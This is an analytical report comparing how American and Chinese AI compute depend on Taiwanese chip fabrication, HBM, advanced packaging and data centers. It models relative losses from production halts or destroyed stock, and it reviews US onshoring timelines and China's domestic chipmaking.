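# Which side would lose more? How American and Chinese AI depend on chip plants, imported chips, power and data centers

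## What does each AI program depend on, and how can losses be compared?

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in frontier AI, the most capable artificial intelligence models. A country's AI program is all the companies, chips, data centers and staff, public or private, that it uses to develop and run those models. Both programs need advanced chips, a lot of electricity and large data centers, but they get them in different ways. American companies design most of the leading chips and order them from a manufacturer in Taiwan. Chinese companies make some of their own chips, buy others from abroad, legally or through smugglers, and rent more in foreign data centers. A war, a blockade or an export ban could take away any of these inputs. Because the two countries depend on them to different degrees, the same event could set one program back much further than the other.

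What all this equipment provides goes by the name of compute: the computing capacity available for training AI models and for running them afterwards.

### From silicon to a working data center

An AI chip starts as a design. The American company Nvidia is the best-known designer, and Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design chips. Designing a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Most designers own no factory, so they send their files to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs in plants called fabs. The fab builds the chips' patterns on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon usually 300 millimeters across. Each wafer yields many separate pieces called dies, and the logic die does the calculating.

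*What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designed them, contain a logic die from one foundry, TSMC, and that most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan. TSMC in turn relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features onto the silicon.

A logic die would sit idle much of the time if data reached it too slowly, so designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. HBM is stacked in layers and can supply data fast enough. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's HBM, and Epoch AI thinks it was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025. Advanced packaging joins logic dies and HBM into one AI chip. TSMC does most of this as well, with a process it calls CoWoS.

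A count of chips doesn't show which of these parts is scarce. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* converts chip volumes into the HBM, CoWoS packaging capacity and logic wafers they use. This helps with US export licensing, because a license to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China now requires evidence that the sale will not reduce the semiconductor capacity left for American customers. Checking this means calculating how much HBM and packaging capacity an H200 uses.

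Finished chips must be installed in a data center, which also requires networking, ordinary processors, storage, cooling, power delivery, a building and land. None of these is included in the roughly $53 billion that Epoch AI estimates four large designers spent on chip components in 2025. Operators must also pay for electricity. One AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, as much as a microwave oven running continuously. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a whole site's draw at roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so a million such chips would need about two gigawatts.

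An input is a chokepoint if it comes from few places, can't be replaced quickly, and stops the rest when it is missing. TSMC's logic dies, HBM and ASML's machines all qualify. Electricity and data centers are just as necessary, but both countries have many power plants and data center sites, so it is less clear that either input is a national chokepoint.

### Why attacks have become a subject

Strategists discuss attacks on this chain because many of them now treat compute as a source of national power. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a hearing that compute is the most important single input to winning the AI race, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) similarly assume in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power. The stakes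 are higher still if AI can speed up its own development, because a modest lead might then compound. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) places that possibility at the center of the American debate over chip controls. A government that believes this and doubts it can outbuild its rival has a reason to consider taking away the rival's compute. Chips are a plausible target because they are physical, scarce and slow to replace, whereas a developer can copy a trained model in hours. This reasoning has led to the idea of mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each state deters the other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt.

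### Who has how much

Chips differ so widely in computing power that analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), equal to the rated capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. They divide the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

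The correction matters most for China, which has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute because it relies on weaker chips. These figures are estimates that Epoch AI published in October 2026, based largely on customs records, and 何 (2026) reported them from Taipei in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The article wrongly places Epoch AI at the University of Washington, but its main figures match Epoch AI's own. The method works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, which leaves a trail in trade data.

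H100e measures peak arithmetic but not memory or the links between chips, both of which matter when AI models run as agents on long tasks. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that capacity for that kind of work grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute in the ordinary sense grew 2.6 times. Two countries with equal H100e could therefore differ a good deal in what they can run. The comparison still has to use H100e because it is the only unit in which public estimates cover both countries.

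By that measure the gap is very wide. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising, and it gives a figure of 78% for compute acquired in the first half of 2026.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a much lower number for China. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. This excludes smuggled chips and anything that Chinese firms rent abroad. Google's roughly 5 million H100e made up about a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million and about 1 million for Chinese companies. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025 brings China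 to about 1.7 million, or between 8% and 9% of the world total, which closes most of the gap to 10%. But the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which puts China's share anywhere from about 6.5% to 13%, so outsiders know it only to within a factor of two at best.

The United States leads China by less in data centers than in compute. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that the consultancy SemiAnalysis expects the United States to have 56 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2026 and China more than 24. That is a ratio of about 2.3 to 1, compared with about 7 to 1 in compute. The data center ratio is rough, because the capacity figures cover data centers in general and published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. Still, it is consistent with China being much shorter of good chips than of data centers to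 house them.

### Location, ownership and use

The 10% and 5% estimates differ partly because of smuggling and partly because they count different things. A chip can be located in one country, owned by someone in a second and used by someone in a third. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that its data on where large AI systems are located do not establish who uses them, because many systems are available over the network.

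Ownership is the most concentrated of the three. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of that compute is outside the United States, since American cloud companies commonly build abroad. Use differs from ownership because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on and rent the rest from the cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.74 million H100e in use at OpenAI, 1.58 million at Google DeepMind, 1.19 million at Anthropic, about 1 million at Meta's frontier lab and 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. The total is about 6.1 million, or about 30% of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest of the American-owned compute serves other cloud customers or runs advertising and recommendation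 systems.

For China, the important category is rented compute, meaning chips in someone else's data center, often abroad, that a customer uses over the network. American rules generally permit it, with restrictions on who the customer is and what it does. Epoch AI leaves it out of the smuggling estimate because no chip enters China. American companies' own clouds also serve Chinese models to customers, and Bresnick (2026) complains in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that this helps the models spread.

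Which share to use depends on the kind of attack. If data centers in China were physically damaged, China would lose the chips located there, whoever owns them, but keep the compute it rents abroad. If the US ordered cloud companies to drop Chinese customers, China would lose that rented compute but keep the chips at home. An export ban would reduce later deliveries without affecting what is already running. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, caution against treating any of these numbers as evidence of political control. They separate the activities on a country's soil from the activities of firms headquartered there, and the two can differ sharply. For example, Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. They write that neither connection is enough to establish that the government is in control. The same caution applies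 to an American-owned data center in the Gulf or an American-designed chip in a fab in Taiwan.

### Absolute and relative loss

At the end of 2025, in round numbers, the United States had about 75% of the world's 20 million H100e, or 15 million, and China had about 2 million. Suppose the two countries then attack each other, and the United States loses 3 million H100e while China loses 1 million. The United States has lost three times as much in absolute terms, but this is 20% of its compute, while China has lost half. The American program was 7.5 times the size of the Chinese one before the attacks and is 12 times the size afterwards, so the United States has a larger relative lead even though it lost more chips.

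Relative loss is the share of a country's compute that an attack removes, measured against what the country would otherwise have had at a given date. For a question about a race, it is a better measure than absolute loss. If both sides suffer the same relative loss, the ratio of their compute stays what it would have been without the attack, even if they lose very different amounts of equipment.

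Relative loss can mislead when a program is near some minimum size. A country with 15 million H100e that loses a fifth can still do everything it did before on a smaller scale, but a country with 2 million that loses half might have to choose between training its next model and serving its users. The national total is also less informative than it seems, because both countries divide their chips among many companies and purposes. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the compute inside a single project matters most. In its scenario, China has 15% of the world's compute and puts 10 percentage points of that into one national project to catch up. China's current share is smaller than 15%. A government willing to commandeer chips could protect its leading lab from quite a large national loss.

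### Stock and flow

A country's compute consists of a stock, which is what it has already installed, and a flow, which is the new compute it adds in a given period. Destroying data centers reduces the stock, while stopping chip production or blocking delivery reduces the flow. AI compute is growing so fast that the flow often matters at least as much as the stock, even though all of today's work runs on the stock.

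The growth rate comes from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Epoch AI analyst Josh You. The total compute of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. If these sales keep growing at a steady rate, total compute capacity, which is the sum of past sales, eventually grows at that rate too. A separate figure, which shows capacity growing 2.6 times over the past year, suggests that the two rates are roughly the same.

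For example, a program that starts with 1 unit of chips and adds 1.5 units over a year would end the year with 2.5 units if left alone. Two possible attacks on this program show how losses can be compared.

- All chip production stops for a year and nobody touches the installed chips. The program still has 1 unit at the end of the year. It has 1/2.5 = 40% of what it would have had, a relative loss of 60%.
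- Half the installed chips go in a single day and production carries on. The program drops to 0.5, adds the usual 1.5 and ends the year with 2.0. It has 2.0/2.5 = 80% of what it would have had, a relative loss of 20%.

A year without new chips therefore does three times the damage of losing half the installed chips. Even destroying every installed chip would do less damage than a year's halt, since the program would end the year with 1.5 units instead of 2.5, a loss of 40%. Losing half the stock is already an extreme case. According to Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, the world's largest AI data centers, with more than 60 running or under construction in July 2026, account for about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of deployed compute. A program that lost 27% of its stock would be about 11% short a year later.

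Which loss is larger depends on when it is measured. On the day after the attacks, the halt has not reduced the stock of installed chips, while the strike has reduced it by 50%. The two losses become equal after a little over five months, when the stock would have grown by half without either attack. A government should therefore care more about its installed chips if it expects AI to decide an outcome within three months, and more about its supply of new chips if it is planning over years.

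One can also state a loss as a delay, which may be easier to picture. At growth of 2.5 times a year, compute doubles about every nine months, so a program that loses half its stock falls nine months behind its old path. As new chips arrive, the delay shrinks to about three months after one year and about one month after two. Recovery from a year-long halt in production depends on the level at which the fabs restart. If they were idle but undamaged, and demand and investment continued, they might restart at the level they would have reached anyway, and the 60% loss would shrink to 24% by the end of the second year. If they have to restart at the level where they stopped, the program stays a full year behind permanently, with 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had at any later date.

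### What the calculation assumes

The first doubtful assumption is that growth is steady. The yearly growth factor was about 6 in 2023, when developers rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100, and has been about 2.5 since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, an earlier Epoch AI report by Emberson, estimated that total capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, a one-year halt would leave capacity 70% lower than it would otherwise have been.

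The calculations also leave out aging. Chips fail, and developers stop using old ones for their most ambitious models. In Epoch AI's data, the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Aging hardly matters at present growth rates, because the stock grows 2.5-fold a year and chips more than four years old make up less than 3% of it. It would matter more if new chips stopped arriving for a long time, because the whole stock would grow older.

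The assumption most likely to fail is that production and stock are separate. If an attack destroys data centers' buildings, cooling and power connections along with their chips, the next year's deliveries may sit in warehouses, so damage to the stock would also reduce the number of new chips entering use. Epoch AI counts chips when the vendor delivers them to its immediate customer, who may be a server assembler, and installation can follow weeks or months later. If production halted, these uninstalled chips and unsold inventory would keep data centers growing for a while.

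The growth rate of 2.5 times a year is for the world, and so mostly for the United States. Chinese companies' share of the world's compute has fallen over time, so the stock they own, leaving aside smuggled chips, has grown more slowly than the world's. The size of the gap is hard to establish and depends on factors such as Huawei's output and what the US government allows Nvidia to sell. The table shows how losses from the two attacks after one year would vary with the growth rate.

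| Growth of the stock per year | Loss from a one-year halt in new chips | Loss from destroying half the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 70% | 15% |
| 2.5 times | 60% | 20% |
| 2 times | 50% | 25% |
| 1.5 times | 33% | 33% |
| 1.2 times | 17% | 42% |

A program whose compute grows by a factor of more than 1.5 a year loses more from a year without new chips than from the destruction of half its existing ones, while a slower-growing program loses more from the destruction. If China's compute is growing by a factor of, say, 1.3 a year, it would lose less than a quarter of its expected compute in a year-long embargo that stopped all its new chips, but its installed chips would be worth protecting because they would take so long to replace. Losing half its stock would set back a program growing by a factor of 1.5 a year by about 20 months, compared with nine months for one growing by a factor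 of 2.5.

This complicates simple claims about which country is more vulnerable. Slow growth makes a program less sensitive to a halt in new chips and more sensitive to the other kind of attack. If neither country received any new chips for a year, the faster-growing program would lose the larger share. No event is likely to stop all of both countries' new chips, though, and a partial halt causes a proportionally smaller loss. If half of its new chips stop arriving for a year, a program growing 2.5 times a year loses 30% instead of 60%. Each country's loss therefore depends heavily on what fraction of its new chips passes through the place under attack.

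The assumption of steady growth also fits China poorly. The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, tightened the rules in 2023, extended them to Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and partly relaxed them later that year. Each change can raise or lower China's flow within a quarter or two, and a single yearly rate averages out these swings.

### Replacement and substitutes

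How long a loss lasts depends on how quickly a country can replace what is missing, and replacement times vary widely. According to SemiAnalysis, 100 megawatts of data center capacity takes 12 months to build in China. A new chip design takes a year or longer. A leading-edge fab takes several years to build and equip, and then needs more time to reach a good yield, the share of dies that are usable. During a shortage, spending more does not shorten the wait much. Leaders of most major AI companies have said that they want more chips than they can get, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, treats every chip sold to China as one fewer for American and allied buyers. By the same logic, a company that lost a data center could replace its chips quickly only by taking chips that would otherwise go to another buyer.

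Substitutes reduce the harm from a loss without replacing the missing item, and some are already inside the program. The five American labs in Epoch AI's estimates used about 6 million H100e when the United States had around 15 million. A loss of a few million could therefore, in principle, fall on advertising, recommendations and ordinary cloud customers and leave frontier research untouched. For that to happen, the chips' owners would have to choose to give up revenue, or the government would have to order it. A program that already devotes most of its chips to its leading models could not protect them this way.

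Other substitutes come from outside, and the export controls provide a small real-world test of them. When official sales of Nvidia chips to China paused in 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI compute. But Epoch AI warns that this ranking is based on rated speed, which may not reflect performance in use. China's share of world compute also kept falling. A substitute can keep a program running but still leave it growing more slowly than before. Measured against expected compute, that slower growth is a loss that widens every year.

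### Own-side loss

An attack can also set back the attacker's own AI program, either because both sides depended on what was destroyed or because trade between them stops. This own-side loss should be measured in the same units as the damage to the target. Suppose that the target loses 60% of its expected compute and the attacker loses 70%. The target keeps 40% and the attacker 30%, so the ratio of the target's compute to the attacker's rises by a third, and the attacker ends up in a worse relative position despite the great harm it did.

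Both programs could obviously lose from a disruption to the supply of chips from Taiwan, but the American program also depends, less obviously, on supplies from China itself. Ruberry (2026) writes in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that more than 5% of the equipment and materials that go to American chipmakers come from China, as do about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. China also makes roughly half of the world's printed circuit boards, on which chips of every kind are mounted. Losing the Chinese supply would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors, according to USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), a report by the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China.

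That warning covers electronics in general, including defense and aviation, and the effect on AI servers would depend on how quickly board makers elsewhere could replace the lost supply. The 5% figure is not reassuring, because it does not measure how easily buyers could get the items it covers from other suppliers. A server with eight H100 chips contains more than $250,000 worth of processors at the launch price, but it will not start without its circuit board.

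## How much of American AI compute depends on Taiwan?

Nearly every AI chip that an American company installs has passed through Taiwan. American firms do most of the design, and more of the final assembly is happening in Texas, but the steps in between still depend on Taiwan, even when the silicon is made in Arizona.

### From Phoenix to Taiwan and back

Nvidia's Blackwell chip is a useful example because TSMC makes it in both Taiwan and the United States. Each Blackwell data center chip needs two logic dies, both about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. TSMC makes them with a process from its 4-nanometer (nm) family. The number names a generation of manufacturing technology and no longer measures anything on the chip. A smaller number means a newer process, which fits more transistors into the same area.

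TSMC's fab near Phoenix produced its first Blackwell wafer in October 2025 and has since reached volume output. But all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity is in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, and in mid-2026 the company was sending all of its American output there. The wafers travel about 7,000 miles to Taiwan, where workers cut out each die and mount it with a second die and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a silicon base. The HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea or from Micron's fabs in Taiwan and Japan. The substrate, the layer underneath that connects the package to the circuit board, comes mostly from Japan and Taiwan.

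The finished chip goes to a server assembler. Foxconn and Wistron, both Taiwanese companies, are setting up plants in Texas to assemble servers. Server assembly accounts for most of the $500 billion of AI infrastructure that Nvidia plans to produce in the United States over four years. That sum is a poor measure of independence from Taiwan because it counts the full value of each finished system, including the chips packaged in Taiwan.

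Taiwan's share of chip production varies by step. It makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, including those for phones and computers, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). Its share of CoWoS packaging is close to 100%. An AI chip has to go through every step, so the step with the highest share determines how much the United States depends on Taiwan. Even if TSMC moved a third of its logic production to Arizona, a halt in Taiwan would still stop almost every new American AI chip.

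### Nvidia's rivals use the same supplier

Nvidia's chips provide about 60% of the world's AI compute, followed by Google's and Amazon's, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index as summarized by the Taipei Times. Buying from Nvidia's rivals would not help much if production in Taiwan stopped, because TSMC also makes AMD's MI300X, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia and these three designers use the large majority of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM. Using all four designers' chips protects a data center operator against a flawed design or a supplier that overcharges, but the chips all depend on the same packaging lines. Epoch AI's data does not include Microsoft, but TSMC makes its Maia 200 chip too, on a 3 nm process.

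The newest designs depend on Taiwan even more than Blackwell does. Maia 200, Amazon's Trainium3 and Nvidia's Rubin all need a 3 nm process, which Arizona doesn't have yet.

AI servers also need ordinary processors, and they need more of them now that models work as agents and run other software. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman C.C. Wei said nearly all the companies that design these processors are TSMC customers, whichever architecture they use. The processors are probably the easiest part of the server to replace from American sources, since Intel makes them in its own American fabs.

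### What Arizona makes

TSMC's first Arizona fab has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. Pollard and Brown (2026), in *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona*, put the fab's output at up to 24,000 wafers a month, or about 2.3% of the advanced wafers they expect the world to produce in 2026.

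That percentage understates the fab's usefulness for AI, because AI chips use a fairly small share of the world's advanced wafers. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of Blackwell's size. If two-thirds of them work, one wafer supplies 20 two-die chips, and 24,000 wafers a month would supply nearly 6 million chips a year. At about 2.3 H100e each, those chips would provide about 13 million H100e. The world's stock of AI compute was about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and would grow by about 30 million in 2026 at the current rate. By this rough calculation, a single Arizona fab making only Blackwell dies could supply the logic for over 40% of the year's new compute.

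In practice the fab makes many other chips. Apple is its first and largest customer, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026), and expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If those chips average 100 square millimeters, about the size of a phone processor, they use more than half of the 24,000 wafers. In an emergency the US government could presumably order TSMC to give Nvidia priority over Apple, but it would then have many Blackwell wafers and nowhere to package them.

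This makes the packaging plants more urgent than the next few fabs, and it matters when they open. If compute keeps growing 2.5 times a year, the same 13 million H100e would be only about 7% of what the world adds in 2028, when the first American packaging plant for these chips is due to open. Newer designs would get more compute out of each wafer, but the fab's importance to AI will still shrink quickly unless newer fabs join it.

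### What is due, and when

TSMC's second Arizona fab is the closest to joining it. TSMC had planned to start volume production there in 2028, but in January 2026 it moved the date up to the second half of 2027 after American customers asked it to speed up, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). By October the company was installing equipment and had narrowed the date to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's report on its earnings call, *台积电法说会*.

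Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported in July that the third fab should start receiving equipment in September 2027 and that site preparation for the fourth has begun. TSMC's stated target for the third fab is only the end of the decade. If the second fab keeps to its schedule, it will reach volume production less than a year after its equipment arrives. At that pace, the third could start volume production in the second half of 2028, though it will use a newer and harder process.

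The United States has two packaging projects. TSMC wants to have CoWoS and a related method of stacking dies in Arizona before 2029, an executive said in April (Phoenix Business Journal, *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*, 2026). Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a $7 billion site in Peoria, near Phoenix, with Apple and Nvidia as its lead customers. In June, TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor to expand packaging in Arizona (Chen, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*, 2026).

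| Plant | What it will do | Position in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC first fab | 4 nm logic | Running | Since late 2024 |
| TSMC second fab | 3 nm logic | Equipment going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC third fab | 2 nm and newer logic | Equipment due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| TSMC fourth and fifth fabs | 2 nm and newer logic | Early construction | No date |
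| Amkor, Peoria | Advanced packaging | Under construction | Early 2028 |
| TSMC packaging plant | CoWoS and die stacking | Early construction | Before 2029 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | HBM packaging | Early construction | Second half of 2028 |

Tom's Hardware concludes that the first AI chips made and packaged entirely in the United States, with memory packaged in Indiana, will arrive around 2028 or 2029. The memory dies inside the HBM may still come from South Korea, because the Indiana plant only does packaging. By then, newer chips will have replaced all of Blackwell and probably the first generation of Rubin.

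### What the trade agreement commits firms to

The United States and Taiwan signed a trade agreement in January 2026 that is supposed to speed up this construction. Taiwanese companies committed to at least $250 billion of direct investment in American semiconductor and AI industries, and Taiwan's government pledged at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to help finance further investment. Taiwan agreed under the threat of American tariffs on semiconductors, which its companies can avoid only by investing enough in American production.

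These are promises to spend money, which only loosely indicate how many chips will be made. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the agreement with TSMC's announcement in July of a further $100 billion for Arizona, which raised the company's total there to $265 billion and the number of planned plants to 12. But $165 billion of that predates the agreement. On the July call, analysts asked Wei twice for a timetable for the new money. He said there was a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and on customers.

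The investment sums are also easy to count twice. When TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4, 2026, President Trump put the company's investment at $365 billion. TSMC said the same day that the total was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

A tax deadline may affect the pace more than the agreement does. The United States refunds 35% of the cost of a chip plant through a tax credit, but only if construction begins by the end of 2026. Construction of the fifth fab began less than four weeks before that deadline. Later fabs will cost TSMC considerably more unless Congress extends the credit.

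### Could anyone else make the chips?

If an attack or blockade stopped chip production in Taiwan, American designers would look first to Intel and Samsung, the two other companies that make advanced logic. Each design is fitted to one foundry's process, so engineers would have to redo much of the physical layout, make test chips and then improve the yield. Wei, TSMC's chairman, said on the company's call that the whole process takes about five years. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and his estimate includes building new capacity. Moving to a fab that already had room would be quicker, but would still be unlikely to take much less than a year, the minimum for a new cutting-edge design even with a familiar foundry.

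Intel has the most capacity on American soil. Its newest Arizona fab can start more than 10,000 wafers a week on its 18A process, or about 43,000 a month, nearly twice the highest estimate for TSMC's Arizona fab. But Intel expects 18A to reach normal industry yields only in early 2027, and it uses the fab for its own laptop and server processors. None of the leading AI chips has a version for 18A today. The United States would be in a much better position if Nvidia or Google had started one in 2025 as a backup.

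Intel can help sooner with packaging, which it already does at scale in New Mexico. Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028. If those chips matched the current TPUv7 in computing power, they would equal about 7 million H100e, or roughly 4% of the compute the world would add that year at present growth. That would help, but TSMC would presumably still make the dies. Wei welcomed the competition in July because TSMC's shortage of packaging capacity limits how much its customers can grow.

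Samsung is the only company that makes advanced logic and HBM and also does advanced packaging, so it could in principle produce a whole AI chip without Taiwan. It made Nvidia's 2020 generation of gaming chips while TSMC made the data center version, but Nvidia moved the gaming chips back to TSMC for the next generation. In 2025, Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for Samsung to make its AI6 chip at a new fab in Taylor, Texas. But Samsung would struggle to make enough chips to replace Taiwan's. If Taiwan makes 90% of the most advanced logic, then Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Arizona fab share the other 10%, and much of that already has buyers. Samsung has also had trouble with yields on its recent processes, and its Korean plants might not be able to work or ship normally during a war over Taiwan.

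Older processes are easier to find outside Taiwan, but they give much less compute per chip. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, has about a third of the rated capacity of an H100 and about a seventh of a Blackwell's. It also needs HBM and CoWoS packaging, so making older chips like it would not ease the packaging shortage. Chips that use ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM are a more promising fallback, because many companies outside Taiwan can package them. Nvidia already sells such chips, and TSMC's Arizona fab could probably make them. They can run many models well enough, but their slower memory makes them a weak choice for training the largest ones.

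TSMC may also run a fab somebody else builds. In October it was in talks about using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant, and was evaluating sites in Texas for a fab of its own. Neither is likely to matter for several years.

If production in Taiwan stopped, American companies could still draw on chips already in the pipeline. Nvidia and AMD hold inventories, while Google and Amazon leave theirs with manufacturing partners. Some of any inventory is unfinished. Epoch AI points out that some Blackwell chips counted as work in progress in September 2025 had their logic dies but not yet their HBM or packaging. Such chips would be unusable until packaging resumed. TSMC held 82 days of inventory in the third quarter of 2026, most of it presumably in Taiwan. Stocks of finished chips are probably small because demand exceeds supply. TSMC inspects the progress of its customers' data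 centers to make sure that its chips don't end up in storage.

If American companies had three months' supply of finished chips outside Taiwan, which is a generous assumption, they would lose less compute in a year-long halt. In the simple model of a program that grows 2.5 times a year, the loss would be 50% of expected compute instead of 60%.

### What would keep running

A halt in chip supplies from Taiwan would not affect the chips American companies have already installed, so every model would run as before on the first day. The loss would grow over the following months as the data centers planned for that year stayed empty.

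The installed chips would slowly wear out. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, unexpected problems interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, and the chips or their memory caused more than half of these interruptions. That is about one chip or memory fault a year for every ten chips. Operators can clear most faults with a restart or a repair, so probably well below 10% of chips fail permanently each year. Even if 10% did and no replacements came, a year-long halt would leave 64% less compute than expected, instead of 60% less. Failures would become serious only if the halt lasted several years or operators ran out of spare parts, many of which also come from Taiwan.

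If American companies could not buy new chips, they would keep their old ones running for as long as they worked, so obsolescence is less of a worry than it looks. Large cloud companies normally write off their servers over five or six years, and developers stop training frontier models on a chip sooner than that, because a better one is available. A new chip also does more work for the same electricity, so an operator short of power gains by replacing old chips. A rival that still received new chips would pull ahead, but China's program is also exposed to a loss of supply from Taiwan.

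### How much will change by 2030?

The Trump administration wants domestic production to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term in January 2029. Taiwan's government has called moving 40% of its chip capacity to the United States "impossible". The American target would require moving less than that, because American demand is only part of what Taiwan's fabs supply. So the target could be achievable even if Taiwan is right, but it looks out of reach by January 2029. By then, TSMC expects to have two Arizona fabs in volume production, perhaps three, and packaging plants that have barely started.

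Other optimistic figures are projections for later years. The City of Phoenix expects Arizona to have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below once all the announced fabs are complete, but TSMC has set no date for most of them. Pollard and Brown cite an estimate from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, that the United States could reach at least 28% of the world's advanced capacity. The association first made that projection for 2032. The figure includes Intel's and Samsung's American fabs, which can't make a TSMC customer's chip unless the chip is redesigned.

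Another commentary from the Stimson Center is skeptical, arguing that American output is unlikely even to keep pace with rising demand and that matching Taiwan's cluster of suppliers and skilled workers will probably take decades. TSMC's building plans support the first point. Over the next few years, the company is building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six in all other countries combined, some of them in Japan. It also expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027, before Arizona makes any 2 nm chips.

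But the United States can reduce its risk without matching Taiwan, and the skeptics' argument is weaker here. Making 10% of its AI chips at home would be enough to keep replacing failed chips and give the leading labs some new ones each year. In 2030, the United States seems more likely to make and package between 10% and 30% of its AI chips at home than 40%. If compute is still growing 2.5 times a year, the country would then lose between 42% and 54% of its expected compute in a one-year halt in Taiwan, compared with nearly 60% today. Reaching the administration's 40% target would reduce the loss to 36%, provided that HBM still arrived from South Korea.

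## How much AI compute can China make for itself?

China can already make and package AI chips without sending them to Taiwan, which the United States probably won't manage before 2028, but China can't make many. Huawei designs most of the chips, and SMIC, a foundry based in Shanghai, makes most of the logic dies. Huawei's 2026 output will probably provide less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia's, and a good part of Huawei's output uses foreign memory.

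### How SMIC makes 7 nm chips

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China, so SMIC uses the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV). DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nm, compared with 13.5 nm for EUV. A DUV machine cannot print lines closer together than about 80 nm in a single exposure, and a 7 nm-class process needs roughly half that spacing. SMIC therefore uses multi-patterning, which splits the pattern for a layer across several masks and prints them one after another, with each new set of lines in the gaps left by the last.

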